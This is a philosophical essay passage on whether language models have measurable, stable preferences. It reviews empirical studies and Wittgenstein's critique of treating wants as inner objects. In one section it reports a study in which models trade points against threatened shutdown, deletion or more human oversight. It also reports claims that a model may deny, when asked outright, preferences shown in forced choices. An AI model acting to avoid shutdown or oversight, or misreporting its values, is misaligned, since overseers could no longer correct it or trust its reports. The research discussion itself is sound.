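The opening example involves a judgement of this kind. The model picked alphabetizing five times in a hundred, and we can treat those picks as noise from the sampling software or as part of what the model prefers. Wang and colleagues made a similar judgement when they treated a tendency to pick option A as a bias rather than a preference for whichever option comes first. That is surely the sensible reading, but it rests on a view about what is worth wanting, and they could not have got that view from the picks.

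## Whether language models choose as if they had stable preferences

Ramsey's method would require more of a language model than picking the same option 95 times out of a hundred. The model's ranking would have to be transitive and stay the same when the experimenter rewords the options or swaps their order. The model would also have to be really indifferent between some offers, and its choices between gambles would have to fit its utilities and credences.

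### Five hundred outcomes, two at a time

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) make the boldest claims, in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and showed them in pairs to 23 models. They asked each model which state of the world it would prefer and told it to reply only "A" or "B". This is close to the question Bradley suggested asking, and it can be asked without bringing about either outcome.

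With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 possible pairs. By default, the researchers sampled about 9,000. In the version that Mazeika and colleagues presented at NeurIPS, an AI conference, they collected 20 answers for each pair, ten in each order, and pooled them. They then fitted a model devised by the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in which each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and

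P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a parrot has an average utility of 0.5, a kayak has −0.5 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should pick the parrot 84 per cent of the time.

For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, the fitted utilities predicted the majority answer in 92.0 per cent of the pairs kept out of the fitting, against 50.3 per cent for random answers. On average, 90.3 per cent of GPT-4o's answers to a pair favoured the same outcome. For random answers the figure was 58.7 per cent, about the average majority share in 20 tosses of a fair coin. Mazeika and colleagues say that preference cycles (x over y, y over z, z over x) fell below 1 per cent for the largest models. They give GPT-4o's rate as a logarithm, −1.61, which is about 2.5 per cent if the base is 10, as in the chart in the paper's first version.

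The researchers also offered gambles, such as a 50 per cent chance of $100 and a 50 per cent chance of nothing. They fitted a utility for each gamble from the model's choices and compared it with the average of the prizes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. The typical gap between the two was smaller in models that scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The correlation was −0.91 when the gambles stated the probabilities, and the trend was similar but weaker when the model had to work them out. In one gamble of the second kind, a Democrat winning the presidency in 2028 had roughly the utility expected from the utilities of the individual candidates.

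These tests check whether utilities and probabilities fit together. Unlike Ramsey's fourth step, they don't solve for a credence, and the remaining errors would make that hard. The lowest value marked on the later version's chart of errors is 0.3, on a scale where most utilities lie between about −3 and 3. Ramsey's formula divides by the difference between the two prizes' utilities, so if that difference is 2 and we misjudge the gamble's utility by 0.3, the credence would be wrong by 0.15.

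Mazeika and colleagues then asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. That is far above chance when there are many paintings, but the fitted utilities still often failed to predict the models' open-ended answers.

### Near-ties and the wording of the question

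After each round, the fitting procedure selects pairs whose fitted utilities are close and which have had few comparisons. This helps put neighbouring outcomes in the right order, but the procedure never ranks two outcomes as equal. The fitted averages will almost always differ a little, and the accuracy score treats a majority of 11 to 9 the same as one of 20 to 0. With 20 answers, an indifferent model would produce a majority for one option 82 per cent of the time.

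Pooling answers from the two orders also makes a model that always answers "A" look indifferent. The researchers use decisiveness as a proxy for completeness, so a model that is indifferent less often looks more complete, even though a complete ranking can include ties.

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the wording mattered by putting the questions to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in seven languages. They also varied the phrasing, punctuation and labels, and in another test they inserted long software logs before the question. The appendices to *Utility Engineering* report high correlations between the utilities from all these versions. This is good evidence that the broad ranking is not a product of one prompt. But a high correlation across 500 outcomes still allows many reversals. If the utilities are normally distributed and two versions correlate at 0.95, they will rank about one pair in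 ten in opposite orders, and most of these pairs will have similar utilities.

All these variations also forced the model to choose, so it couldn't answer that it had no preference or that it couldn't own a kayak. Other outcomes include becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, and it isn't clear who "you" refers to. A stable ranking may belong to the Assistant or to some other character, and we can't tell which from consistency alone.

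The study's most disturbing results depend on indifference points. To find how GPT-4o trades lives in one country against lives in another, the researchers fitted a curve to each country,

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b,

where N is the number of lives, and worked out where two curves reach the same height. They concluded that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Because the curves are logarithmic, small errors in utility make large differences to the exchange rate. If a is 0.5 for both countries, lowering one curve by 0.5 multiplies the rate by 2.7. Mazeika and colleagues add that the same model may deny valuing one country's people above another's if someone asks it outright. They take the pattern in the forced choices to show what it really values. One could equally conclude that it gives different answers to different questions.

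### Twelve models choose portfolios

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, used a narrower task that gave them more control. They asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios described only by expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. The models had to answer with a single letter and without reasoning first. For seven models with public weights, they read the logits directly. For the other five, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, they estimated the probability of each answer mostly from repeated responses.

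They assumed that a portfolio's value to the model is

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²),

where μ is now the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β measures aversion to risk. All twelve models came out risk averse, with β between about 0.003 and 0.011. Take a safe portfolio with a return of 6 per cent and a standard deviation of 10, and a risky one with 10 and 30. The two are equally good when β is about 0.0046. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba with a β of 0.0031, should favour the risky portfolio, and Ministral 3 8B, from the French company Mistral, should favour the safe one with its β of 0.0114.

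Buchanan and Foster also ran six tests of rationality, each scored from 0 to 1.

| Test | What a perfect score requires | Lowest and highest model scores |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | All the probability goes to the permitted letters | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Both letters are equally likely when they label the same portfolio | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | A portfolio with a higher return and lower risk is the likelier pick | 1.000 for every model |
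| Transitivity | Choices from three separate pairs form no cycle | 0.857 to 1.000 |
| Continuity | As one portfolio gradually improves, the preference passes through a tie | 1.000 for every model |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a third portfolio worse than both others leaves the odds between those two unchanged | 0.122 to 0.920 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest transitivity score, and every other model scored at least 0.957. "Completeness" here only means answering the question in the required form. An agent with no ranking could also answer "A", so completeness in this sense doesn't show that the model ranks every pair.

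The failures are large. GPT-4o's reflexivity score of 0.009 means that when both letters labelled the same portfolio, the model picked one letter more than 99 per cent of the time. Google's Gemma 4 31B averaged 0.122 for independence. In a single comparison, that score would mean that adding a useless third portfolio had changed the odds between the first two by a factor of about 15.

Before running most of the tests, the researchers removed the effect of position by presenting each pair in both orders and taking half the difference between the two logit gaps. Suppose a model's preference for portfolio X contributes 1 to the gap and being listed first contributes 1.5. The gap in favour of the first option is then 2.5 when X is listed first and 0.5 when X is listed second. Half the difference is 1, which is the contribution from the preference. The near-perfect transitivity scores therefore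 describe choices after this correction. In its actual choices, the model in this example favours whichever portfolio is listed first, despite its slight preference for X.

### Why ties matter so much

Position affects some choices more than others. In a further analysis of the seven open models, Buchanan and Foster counted how often a model favoured the same position in both orders, meaning that position, not content, settled the choice. This never happened when one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It happened in 14 per cent of pairs that required trading one against the other, and in 42 per cent of pairs that were equally good according to the fitted utilities. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, the last figure was 59 per cent.

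Buchanan and Foster say that favouring one of two identical portfolios has no economic consequence, because the investor gets the same portfolio either way. That is true for the investor, but such a bias is a serious problem for someone using Ramsey's method, who takes all his measurements where the two options are equal.

Suppose that, for the assistant that values the poem at 1 and the spreadsheet at 0, each unit of utility adds 4 to the logit gap and being listed first adds 1.5. A task exactly as good as a coin-flip between the two should have a utility of 0.5. But the assistant favours the task over the coin-flip whenever its utility is above 0.125 if we list it first, and only above 0.875 if we list it second. Between these values, which cover three-quarters of the distance from the spreadsheet to the poem, the assistant favours whichever option we list first. Averaging the logit gaps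 from the two orders puts the point of indifference at 0.5, but only if being listed first adds the same amount in both orders.

Position may not work like a constant bonus. On the menus Buchanan and Foster used to estimate risk aversion, the average bonus for being listed first was about 1.4 for Qwen 3 14B, but the model's reflexivity score of 0.001 implies a gap of more than 7 when the two portfolios are identical. For Qwen 3 8B, the average effect changed direction when the researchers drew the menus at random.

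A researcher who can see only a model's answers has less information than one who can read its logits. Suppose the model's preference for a task adds 0.5 to the logit gap, and position adds 5 in favour of whichever task comes first. Without the effect of position, the model would pick the preferred task 62 per cent of the time, and the researcher would soon notice the preference. With it, the model picks that task 99.6 per cent of the time when it comes first and 1.1 per cent when it comes second. The average is 50.3 per cent, and she would need several thousand trials to distinguish this from indifference. If she could read the logits, she would recover the preference of 0.5 from one pair of prompts.

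Rewording can change more than choices between nearly tied options. When Buchanan and Foster described the same portfolios in a compact table instead of sentences, Llama 3.1 8B's estimated β fell from 0.0091 to 0.00015, a factor of about 60. Those estimates imply that Llama would favour the safe portfolio in my earlier pair when the description is in sentences and the risky one when it is in a table. A description of Llama's attitude to risk would therefore have to mention the layout. Gemma 4's β hardly changed, so models differ greatly in how much the layout affects them.

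Letting models reason before answering increased the average effect of position in the four small models tested, and reversed its direction in one of them. A model may pick an option early in its reasoning and then produce arguments for it, though this is only a guess at the cause.

### Is a logit a utility?

Buchanan and Foster go further than earlier researchers by treating the logits as utilities that we can observe. In economics, a random utility model says that a person picks the option with the highest total of a fixed utility and a random disturbance. If the disturbances follow a particular bell-shaped but lopsided curve, called the Gumbel distribution, then

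U(i) = u(i) + τ × ε(i)

gives exactly the probabilities with which a language model picks its next token. Here u(i) is the logit of token i, τ is the temperature and ε(i) is the disturbance. Economists have to infer u from people's choices. With an open model, a researcher can read it from the machine.

The proof is correct, but it applies to every token a language model produces. If the prompt is "The capital of France is", "Paris" will have a high logit, which we could call a high utility by the same theorem. Nobody would conclude that the model wants Paris to be the capital. Llama 3.1 70B gave about a quarter of its probability to tokens other than the permitted letters. Buchanan and Foster note that some models tend to begin an answer with a formatting symbol such as an asterisk. If logits were simply utilities, such a model would sometimes value an asterisk more than either portfolio.

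The interesting claim is therefore a further assumption that Buchanan and Foster make, which is that

u(i) = κ × V(i) + ζ,

where V(i) is the value of the option that token i labels, κ is a constant and ζ is the same for all tokens in a prompt. This could be false, and the six tests give us some idea of when it is. If two letters label the same portfolio, V is the same for both, so their logits should be equal. They usually aren't. If a third portfolio is irrelevant, the gap between the other two should stay the same, and it usually doesn't. So a letter's logit does reflect more than the option it labels.

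After the correction for position, the formula for V explained between 89 and 98 per cent of the variation in the open models' logit gaps on menus chosen to contain large differences. On randomly chosen menus, it explained between 48 and 71 per cent. Some of this drop is expected, because any formula fits better when the differences are large. Still, the formula leaves much of the variation in the logits unexplained.

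Even with a perfect fit, a logit gap wouldn't be a difference in Ramsey's utility, because his scale depends on gambles. If the poem beats proofreading by 2 logits and proofreading beats the spreadsheet by 2, then proofreading is halfway between the poem and the spreadsheet on the logit scale. On Ramsey's scale, it is halfway only if the model is indifferent between proofreading and a coin-flip between the other two. A cautious model might prefer proofreading to the coin-flip. We would then have one scale for how reliably the model picks an option and another for how it trades risks, and we couldn't use the first to infer missing values on the second.

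So it seems best to call a logit a propensity to produce a token in a given context. When the tokens label options, and the propensity stays with the same options even when their labels, order and wording change, it is good evidence of a preference in the thin sense of a stable disposition to choose.

### An argument that coherence was impossible

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* (2024), Simon Goldstein argued that systems that predict the next word must have incoherent preferences, because choosing an action for its value has a different structure from choosing the description of an action that is most likely to follow some text. He concluded that their preferences must be intransitive, which would make them open to a "money pump", in which an agent pays for a series of swaps, each for something it prefers, and ends up with what it started with and less money.

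The later results don't support this as a claim about how models behave in tests. Four of Buchanan and Foster's twelve models produced no cycles. The researchers also trained Llama 3.1 8B so that its logit gaps would match a chosen utility function. For a target β of 0.0001, the trained model's β was 0.000087, and the formula explained 99.9 per cent of the variation on portfolios it hadn't seen in training. They describe this estimate as statistically consistent with the target, although their standard errors put it slightly outside the 95 per cent interval. At least for portfolios, then, a model's word probabilities can be trained to closely follow a utility function.

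A finite test can't show that a model would never produce a cycle, and correcting for position hides an easy way to produce one. If a model favours whichever option comes first, and three portfolios are nearly equal, then offering X before Y, Y before Z, and Z before X will lead it to choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. Someone who controls the order of the offers could charge it a small fee for each swap. Goldstein was right that these systems are exploitable, at least near a tie, but the weakness comes from how they respond to the way options are presented. His argument was supposed to hold for any next-word predictor, but training can greatly reduce this weakness. The trained Llama, for example, scored 0.994 for reflexivity.

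### Points against shutdown

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) report a much more sceptical result in *Beyond Mimicry*. They tested whether models make trade-offs over things that might matter to an AI system. A model chose 1, 2 or 3 and got that many points. The prompt told it to maximise its points but added that choosing 3 would bring something unwelcome, such as shutdown, deletion, less computing power or more human oversight, with a severity from 0 to 10. In another version, choosing 2 earned the model free time. The researchers ran each prompt 50 times at each of the 11 levels.

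They fitted a curve to show how the chance of choosing 3 changed with severity. The curve crosses 50 per cent at the "switch point", where the model is about as likely to take the extra point as to give it up. This is a noisy version of Ramsey's indifference. Only 15 of 48 combinations of model and scenario had a switch point within the range tested. In 26 combinations, or 54.2 per cent, they found no trade-off. They classed 10.4 per cent of combinations as coherent according to the abstract, which would be five, but 8.3 per cent according to the introduction, which would be four.

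Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that current systems lack unified preferences, but a model that never changes its choice is only weak evidence of incoherence. A model that chooses 3 every time makes no trade-off, but it is doing exactly what the prompt told it to do. It may care much more about following instructions than about shutdown, or it may not believe that a number in a game will shut anything down. Either attitude could be part of a coherent set of preferences. Erratic choices are better evidence. The researchers found unstable transitions, where the model's choices didn't change in an orderly way as severity increased, in 45.8 per cent of combinations.

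This helps to explain how one study can find coherent value systems and another almost none. Many of the choices in Mazeika and colleagues' study are easy, because the options range from an asteroid striking the Earth to winning a kayak. Mikaelson and colleagues set an explicit instruction against a threat that the model has little reason to believe. The studies also measure coherence differently. A model that picked the better portfolio only 51 per cent of the time would get a perfect score for monotonicity from Buchanan and Foster, and the same slight leaning could count as a correct prediction in Mazeika and colleagues' accuracy score. In *Beyond Mimicry*, a model counts as coherent only if its choices change substantially as the stakes rise. A model could therefore pass the first two tests and fail the third with the same preferences.

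### Do the preferences carry over?

If a model's preferences are stable, those found in one task should help predict its choices in another. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tested this with three games in which a player's interests conflict with the group's. Depending on the game, players decide how much to contribute to a common fund, have to prevent a shared disaster, or draw on a shared resource. The researchers also gave the models 15 standard tests that economists use to measure concerns such as generosity and dislike of inequality.

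Their method estimates preferences and mistakes together. Suppose contributing costs a player 2 now and brings back 3 in the next round. If the player gives future gains a weight of δ, contributing is worth

−2 + 3δ,

so it pays only when δ is above two-thirds. A model that keeps its money may be selfish, or it may be giving the next round too little weight. Abels and colleagues estimate δ along with how much the model cares about its own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. They also allow for planning only one step ahead, repeating the last move and choosing at random. This doesn't escape the problem of separating aims from mistakes, since the researchers have to decide in advance which mistakes are possible and what the model expects its partner to do. But they can check whether their assumptions lead to good predictions.

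Preferences from the standard tests did not consistently predict what language models did in the games. Models fitted to a language model's choices in one game had some predictive value in the others. Abels and colleagues think this suggests that the games reveal something about how a language model makes decisions that the standard tests miss. That seems reasonable, though a fitted model captures habits as well as preferences. If a language model tends to repeat its last move in every game, that habit could account for some of the predictive value across games.

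Abels and colleagues also used prompts to give each language model 24 different characters, such as one that cares about the environment. The preferences they inferred broadly followed these instructions, but how closely depended on the model, the game and the concern in question. So when a language model looks after a shared resource, we can't yet say whether the preference belongs to the model or to the character in the prompt. We would have to see what it does with a different character, and Abels and colleagues found that the preferences they inferred then usually changed.

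## Wittgenstein's objections to determinate inner states

Wittgenstein, whose later work inspired Kripke's sceptic, thought it was confused to treat even a person's preference as a definite inner state, with their choices only clues to it. People seem to think of a language model this way when they ask what it really prefers after seeing its choices change with the layout of the prompt or the character it is playing.

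In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein (1953) credited his conversations with Ramsey in the last two years of Ramsey's life with helping him see grave mistakes in his first book. The *Investigations*, published two years after Wittgenstein's death, consists largely of numbered remarks, many of them exchanges with an imaginary opponent, so readers have to work out the premises and conclusions for themselves.

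### What he attacks and what he leaves alone

Schroeder (2018), in *Wittgenstein and His Legacy*, calls the view Wittgenstein attacks the "inner-object model". We expect nouns to name things, as "tree" and "house" do, so we suppose that "belief", "wish" and "understanding" name things too (or at least states, processes or events), and we imagine these inside a private container that only its owner can look into. On this model, "she wants an apple" is true if and only if the right item is in the container, whatever she says or does. This picture goes back to Descartes. Schroeder thinks Wittgenstein objected to it for making thoughts and feelings too much like chairs and tables in a room that other people can't enter, rather than for separating the mind too sharply from the physical world.

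Someone can hold a similar picture of a language model without believing in souls. On this picture, "it prefers writing metaphors" would be true if the network contained a particular arrangement of numbers.

Wittgenstein did not deny that people have thoughts, wishes and pains, though his opponent in sections 304 to 308 keeps accusing him of it. The opponent insists that an inner process takes place when someone remembers something, and Wittgenstein replies that to deny this would be to deny that anyone ever remembers anything. He rejects only the idea that the picture of an inner process shows us how we use the word "remember". The opponent then asks whether he is a behaviourist in disguise, who thinks that everything except behaviour is a fiction. Wittgenstein answers that if he is talking about a fiction, it is a "grammatical" one. By grammar he means the rules for using a word, so the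 fiction is that "remember" names a process in the way "digest" does.

In section 308, Wittgenstein traces the philosophical problem about mental states and processes to a step that seems innocent. We say that there are such states and processes, leave open what they are, and expect to learn more about them one day. But we already have a definite idea of what learning more about a process involves, and this commits us to thinking of mental processes as like physical ones. When that comparison breaks down, we seem forced to deny that there are any mental processes. Belief in inner objects and behaviourism therefore start from the same step. A researcher also takes this step if she says that a model's preference for metaphors must be some state inside it, whose nature we will discover later.

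### A beetle in every box

In section 293, Wittgenstein imagines that everyone has a box with something in it that they call a "beetle". Nobody can look into anyone else's box, and everyone claims to know what a beetle is only from looking at their own. The boxes might all contain different things. The contents might keep changing, or a box might be empty. If these people nevertheless have a use for the word "beetle", it can't be as the name of the thing in the box. Applied to pain, the argument goes like this:

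1. If "pain" named an object that only its owner could observe, these objects could differ from person to person, or be missing, and nobody could ever find out.
2. Such differences would therefore have no effect on how people use the word "pain".
3. Whatever has no effect on how people use a word is no part of its meaning.
4. So a private object would be no part of the meaning of "pain".

Schroeder calls this the idle-wheel argument, after Wittgenstein's comparison with a wheel that can turn without moving anything else. The argument shows that pain isn't a private object of this kind. It doesn't show that there is no pain, because pain obviously matters to how we use the word "pain".

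One objection to the second premise is that the beetle in the box may be what makes people talk as they do. Wittgenstein's opponent says something like this in section 296, insisting that something accompanies his cry of pain and that he cries because of it. If he would have stayed silent with an empty box, the contents do affect how he uses the word, even though nobody else can see them. Wittgenstein only asks whom the opponent is informing of this, which is not much of an answer. This is a good objection to anyone who concludes that inner causes are irrelevant. But it doesn't defend the idea of a private object, because a state with regular effects on what people say and do isn't hidden from others as the beetle is.

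The argument is therefore strongest against claims about feelings that make no difference to behaviour, and weakest against claims about causal states. If a language model's weights are public, a researcher can read every one of them, but she would still have to decide which to call a preference.

It is hard to see what someone would be claiming if they said that an assistant secretly preferred the spreadsheet to the poem, even though nothing it would do in any circumstances would show it. They might compare the assistant to Queen Victoria, an example Schroeder discusses. She presumably either did or didn't remember her wedding day just before she died, though nobody will ever know which. Schroeder argues that we know what it means to say she remembered it because we can tell in countless other cases whether someone remembers something. We have no such cases for a preference that nothing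 could ever reveal.

### Knowing how to go on

In section 151, one person writes down 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 while another looks for the rule. Suddenly the second person, B, says "Now I can go on". He may have tried out formulas until he found that

a(n) = n² + n − 1

fitted. He may have noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10. Or he may have recognised the series, or simply continued it with a feeling that it was easy.

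Wittgenstein argues that none of these events is the understanding, because they can happen without it and B can understand without any particular one of them. For example, a formula may come into B's head without his being able to use it. He adds that if we found something that happened every time, we would still have to say why *that* was the understanding. He concludes that understanding is not a process that accompanies what B says or writes. When the formula occurs to B, the circumstances, such as his having learned algebra, justify him in saying he can go on.

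Schroeder says that thinking requires understanding, which is a capacity, and that capacities and processes belong to different categories. Wittgenstein illustrates the difference by asking whether you know how to play chess all the time or only while you are making a move, and whether you know the whole of chess during each move. These questions are odd, and it would be just as odd to ask whether a model prefers metaphors only during the fraction of a second in which it computes the letter A.

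The obvious objection is that Wittgenstein has considered only things that B might notice, such as formulas and feelings. Understanding could instead be a lasting brain state that gives B the ability to continue. Wittgenstein answers in section 149 that if we speak of a state of an apparatus, we ought to have a way of recognising it from how the apparatus is built, apart from what it does. Nobody in the 1940s could recognise understanding from how the brain is built, but that gap in knowledge doesn't show that there was no such state.

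Wittgenstein allows that a machine, unlike a person, could begin to read at a definite moment. In section 157, he imagines a teacher who trains people as "reading-machines", to turn written marks into sounds whether or not they understand them. A pupil gets words right by accident at first, and later does so regularly. Wittgenstein thinks it makes no sense to ask which word the pupil really read first, because what changed was his behaviour. But if the reader were a machine like a pianola, a mechanical piano that plays from punched paper rolls, we could say that it began to read when someone connected certain parts. A language model resembles both the pupil and the pianola. An engineer can record how every weight changes at each step of training, yet the change from picking tasks at random to usually picking metaphors may be as gradual as the pupil's.

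### A minute of hope

Wittgenstein gives another argument in section 584, about a man who sits in his room hoping that someone will bring him money. Suppose we could cut one minute of this out of its context. The same words and feelings might occur in a world without money, where they couldn't be a hope of getting any. He compares this with a coronation. Where gold was the cheapest metal and people thought its gleam vulgar, a crown would be a parody of a respectable hat. The argument is that, because the same minute could occur in surroundings where it would not be a hope for money, nothing in the minute itself makes it one.

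A belief may involve even less. Someone who sits down on a chair believes it will hold him, but he needn't think about it. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Wittgenstein says that to see what a mathematician's belief in it amounts to, we should look at what the belief leads her to do. If she searches for a proof, for instance, we should then look at what her searching consists in.

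In this context, Wittgenstein makes his best-known remark on the subject, that an inner process "stands in need of outward criteria" (section 580). Schroeder explains that a criterion counts as evidence because of what a word means, while experience teaches us to treat a symptom as evidence. Crying and clutching one's leg are criteria of pain, but a falling barometer is only a symptom of rain. Criteria can mislead us, because people can pretend. Schroeder replies that pretence has its own criteria and requires intelligence and a motive, so it makes no sense to suspect a baby of it, or to suspect someone with an obvious and severe injury of pretending for months.

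Suppose a researcher finds a pattern of activity that occurs in a model whenever it is about to pick metaphors. On this account, the pattern is a symptom of a preference for metaphors. She could discover that the two are connected only because she already had another way to tell when the model had the preference, presumably from its choices.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows a reversed reading, on which the assistant that omits postscripts really wants to leave letters untranslated. Criteria also help against this reading. If trying to get something is a criterion of wanting it, anyone who accepts the reading is misusing the word "want". But we can't use criteria to decide whether the assistant overlooks postscripts or has no wish to translate them, since we say both of people who leave something out.

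Wittgenstein's example is compatible with hope being an inner state. A banknote is money only because of banks, laws and shops, but it is still a piece of paper. Similarly, hope may be a brain state that counts as hope for money because of its history and surroundings. But the example shows that someone who examined only the brain state couldn't tell what the hope was for, just as a chemist couldn't tell from the paper and ink alone what a banknote would buy.

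### Order out of chaos

Wittgenstein also denied that an orderly process in the brain must correspond to each thought. In sections 608 to 611 of *Zettel*, a collection of remarks that his editors published in 1967, he supposes that orderly impulses leave the brain when someone speaks or writes, but asks why the order should continue further back towards the centre. He suggests that it might arise out of chaos. He imagines plants whose seeds always grow into the kind of plant they came from, although nothing in the seed corresponds to the plant. We would have to know a seed's history to predict what would grow from it. Similarly, someone might recognise a man they met years ago even though the meeting had left no trace in their nervous system.

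The argument has two premises. The first is that we can describe such cases without contradicting ourselves. The second, which Wittgenstein also suggests in section 376 of the *Investigations*, is that we learn words like "think" and "remember" without anyone pointing to a brain process. He concludes that a thought need not correspond to anything physiological, and that it may be impossible to read people's thoughts from their brains.

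The example of the seeds has held up badly as a guess about nature. In 1953, James Watson and Francis Crick described the structure of DNA, and biologists can now tell from a seed's DNA what kind of plant it will grow into. Wittgenstein's defenders can say that he only wanted to challenge the certainty that there *must* be a trace. In section 158 of the *Investigations*, he imagines someone who is sure that learning to read sets up a new connection in the brain, and asks whether that person knows this or just finds it a convincing form of explanation.

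A language model is a poor candidate for order arising out of chaos because, apart from tiny numerical differences between runs, its scores for the next token depend only on its design, its weights and the text it has received. If two models of the same design score A and B differently on the same prompt, their weights must differ. It doesn't follow that each model has a separate part corresponding to its preference. A preference for metaphors might depend on millions of weights that also affect many other outputs, and it might look simple only in the model's choices.

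### The apple and the punch

Bertrand Russell tried to explain desire without inner objects in *The Analysis of Mind* (1921). On his theory, discomfort sets off restless behaviour that continues until something brings relief, and whatever brings relief is what the person or animal desired. Wittgenstein replied in *Philosophical Remarks*, which he wrote around 1930, that if he wanted to eat an apple and someone took away his appetite by punching him in the stomach, Russell's theory would imply that he had wanted the punch.

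The *Investigations* makes the same point. In sections 440 and 441, Wittgenstein says that "I should like an apple" doesn't mean "I believe an apple will stop my feeling of dissatisfaction", and that an event can stop someone's wishing without fulfilling the wish. He adds that he might get what he wished for and not be satisfied.

Russell made an exception for interruptions, so he could say that the punch interrupted the behaviour without completing it. But to know which events are interruptions, we seem to need to know already what the person wanted. Hopkins's *Rules, Privacy, and Physicalism* discusses a passage in which Wittgenstein raises the same difficulty about orders. Someone proposes that the meaning of the marks on a pianola roll is their effect. A pianola in bad condition would produce hisses and bangs, so he revises the proposal to their effect on a pianola in good condition.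 The meaning of an order would then be its effect on an obedient man. Wittgenstein asks what the criterion of obedience is. We can't say that a man is obedient if he does what the order means, because we were trying to explain what it means. Kripke's critics face a similar circle when they try to say which of a person's dispositions are mistakes.

Wittgenstein's punch example is a good argument against inferring an AI system's goals from whatever makes it stop. If an AI agent searches for a missing file until it reaches its time limit, the simplest version of Russell's theory implies that the agent wanted to run out of time.

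Ramsey's method avoids this mistake because it relies on comparisons between options, not on what ends the behaviour, so the example does not refute him. A hungry man offered an apple or a punch in the stomach takes the apple. Likewise, we can offer the agent the file or an early end to its search and see which it takes.

Comparisons still leave part of the problem unsolved. A man who takes an apple over a pear may want an apple, or he may want the sweeter fruit, and the experimenter's label for the option doesn't determine which. With people, we can usually settle this by talking to them. If we give the man a sweeter pear instead, he can say that he didn't ask for that. Wittgenstein says in section 445 that an expectation and its fulfilment make contact in language. A language model therefore has an advantage over Bradley's earthworms, because it can say what would count as getting what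 it asked for, although saying so may or may not express a wish.

### What the objections leave standing

If Wittgenstein is right, we shouldn't demand an inner representation before we say that a system has a preference. Suppose the abilities of Rudolfo, the alien tax lawyer, and the circumstances in which he uses them justify us in saying that he understands the tax code. If surgeons then found no representation of the code inside him, that wouldn't show we were wrong. For the same reason, a researcher who found no separate representation of metaphors as better than alphabetizing could not conclude that the model didn't prefer metaphors.

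The same arguments count against the idea that an isolated run of forced choices settles a preference to a decimal place. The models that Mazeika and colleagues tested could answer only "A" or "B" when asked about the kayak. A person who wants a kayak might ask what one costs, complain if she got a canoe, or admit that she has nowhere to keep it. The models could do none of this in the experiment, so each answer resembles the minute that Wittgenstein cut out of a hope. If the statistical model then gives the kayak a utility of 0.37, we may take that number for an exact amount of wanting inside the system, although nothing in our ordinary use of "want" would distinguish 0.37 from 0.38.

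Scientists often make vague words precise, as when they report a temperature of 37.4 degrees instead of calling something "hot", and nothing in Wittgenstein's arguments prevents an experimenter from defining a quantity by a procedure. But we trust the decimals of a temperature because different thermometers agree on them, whereas Llama 3.1 8B's estimated aversion to risk depended heavily on how Buchanan and Foster laid out the prompt. Until a utility carries over to other settings, its decimals describe only a model's answers in one experiment. Wang and colleagues restored some of the surroundings by making models start work on what they had picked, but Wittgenstein gives no rule for how much would be enough. In section 145, he asks how far a pupil must continue a series before we can say he has mastered it, and answers that we can't state a limit.

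Wittgenstein's readers disagree about what, if anything, makes such descriptions true. Schroeder often looks to what people would do. Two people may say "Let's play chess" with the same things going through their heads, although one of them mistakenly thinks "chess" means backgammon. Schroeder says that even God might not have been able to see in their minds which game each wanted, but they would respond differently when someone set up the pieces. On this view, some differences in what people want depend on dispositions, though Schroeder denies that Wittgenstein tried to reduce mental states to dispositions.

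The philosopher Julia Tanney is more radical. She rejects the assumption that there must be determinate states, events or dispositions that exist independently of our descriptions of people's minds and make those descriptions true. She still thinks we can have good grounds to accept some descriptions and reject others. If she is right, even a complete list of what a model would choose would only be grounds for saying that it prefers metaphors. The list wouldn't be what makes that description true.

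P. M. S. Hacker, who wrote a long commentary on the *Investigations*, holds that words for thoughts and wishes apply to whole living beings, and that it is a mistake to say that a brain believes or decides something. He would presumably object just as strongly to saying that a layer of a network prefers metaphors. In section 573, Wittgenstein asks what an opinion is a state of, and gives the deliberately ordinary answer that a person, Mr N.N., has it. There is no equally ordinary answer for a language model, because it is unclear whether the network, the Assistant or some other character is choosing.

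### When a model says what it wants

People can usually say what they want without watching themselves choose, and others normally believe them. *Self-Knowledge* (Wright, 2000) examines this authority. Someone who says "I have a headache" needs no evidence for it and can't sensibly wonder whether it is true. If she is sincere and understands the words, she is right. "I hope that noise stops soon" also needs no evidence, but it has less authority because people can deceive themselves about what they hope, believe or want. We may reject a statement of this kind if accepting it would make the rest of the person's behaviour unintelligible.

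Some claims about one's own mind have no special authority. Wright's example is the heroine of Jane Austen's *Emma*, who realises that she loves Mr Knightley by reflecting on how upset she is that her friend loves him. She is interpreting her own reaction and could be wrong. But Wright points out that she had to start from something she could say without interpretation, such as that the news upset her.

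On the inner-object model, people are authorities on their own mental states because only they can observe them. Schroeder objects that someone who observes an object can misidentify it, whereas nobody mistakenly believes that she is in pain. On his account, people in pain don't identify the pain at all. A hurt child cries, and adults teach the child words that replace crying. It is then part of what "pain" means that sincere reports of pain are correct. Wright thinks that Wittgenstein rejected the inner-object explanation without wanting to replace it, because he thought it was a mistake to look for any explanation, a view Wright finds hard to accept.

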